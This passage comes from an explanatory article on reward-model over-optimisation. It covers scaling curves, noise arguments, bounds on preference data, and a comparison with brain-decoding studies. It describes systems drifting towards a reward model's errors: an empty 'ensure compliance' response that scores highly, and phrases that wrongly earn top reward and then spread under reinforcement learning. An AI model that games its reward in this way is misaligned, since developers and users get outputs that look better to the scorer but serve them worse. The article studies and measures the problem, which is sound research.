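where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls after that, although the smaller model's own score keeps rising. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the system chooses from about 1,400 responses. With 60,000 responses, it is down to 1.16. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with β × log d in place of β × d. This rise and fall is called over-optimisation.

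Random errors alone would not cause the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and both average zero. Among responses with a given learned reward, the average true reward is then

learned reward × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of any increase in the learned reward is an increase in the true reward. The system improves less than its score does, but it never gets worse. The true reward can fall only if the errors are different among the highest-scoring responses, which are often unlike those the annotators judged.

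*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an extreme example. A system was asked for a company that gives back to its community, and it responded by repeating advice that companies should "ensure compliance and ensure trust and credibility". The response received a learned reward of 7.1 but a gold reward of −0.9.

Reward models can also give equally good answers very different scores. Viswanathan and colleagues tested answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles, and put Farah below Jack Sock, who had not. Most benchmarks compare a good answer with bad ones, so they rarely detect arbitrary differences between good answers. A system in training can learn to favour the higher-scoring answers even though they are no better. Viswanathan and colleagues reduce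 the problem by estimating how uncertain each score is and treating scores that are close together as ties. In their experiments, this was never significantly worse than using the raw rewards, and often much better.

More preference data delay over-optimisation, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain is at most

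σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is how much responses vary in true reward, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. The system therefore chooses the best of a limited number of candidates, and the expected best of N draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of log N.

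Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain the system could reach closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only 40% when the data grow 500-fold. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. They have not yet tested this relationship with human preferences or full reinforcement learning.

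Neither experiment includes differences between people, because one gold model supplies all the labels and also judges the result, as if a single annotator were the entire public. Over-optimisation happens even in this setup. With real annotators, the number of comparisons, M, can grow while the number of people stays the same, and the extra comparisons would bring the system closer to what those people like. Any cross-person gap would add to the loss these studies measured.

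### Brains do not pursue their decoders' errors

In the brain studies, the researchers chose how the situation changed, either by swapping *Friends* for Chaplin or by holding back two levels of a game. Nothing pushed the participants' brains towards the activity that the model predicts worst. Neurofeedback is a partial exception, because participants see a score computed from their brain activity and try to raise it.

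A system trained on a reward model does move towards the model's mistakes, because training rewards them. Suppose that one response in 10,000 contains a phrase that wrongly earns the top score. The phrase would barely affect the reward model's accuracy on a random test set. But a system that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses will find such a response about 10% of the time, and one that picks from 10,000 will find one about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can then make the phrase common.

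Brain research therefore offers a sound way to test a change of situation that researchers can specify in advance, but it helps much less when the change depends on the model being tested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and in systems that only select among responses. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

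A developer can at least measure the problem by repeating the test at several points during training. Each time, annotators compare the system's current answers with those of the starting version, and the developer checks the reward model's predictions against their choices. Suppose the predictions were accurate before training, but the reward model later predicts that people will prefer the new answers 85% of the time. The original annotators, whose judgements trained the reward model, prefer them 70% of the time, and new annotators 62%. The 15-point gap between the prediction and the original annotators shows how far the system has shifted towards answers that the reward model overrates. The 8-point gap between the two groups of annotators is a cross-person gap, which a test with only the original annotators would not detect.
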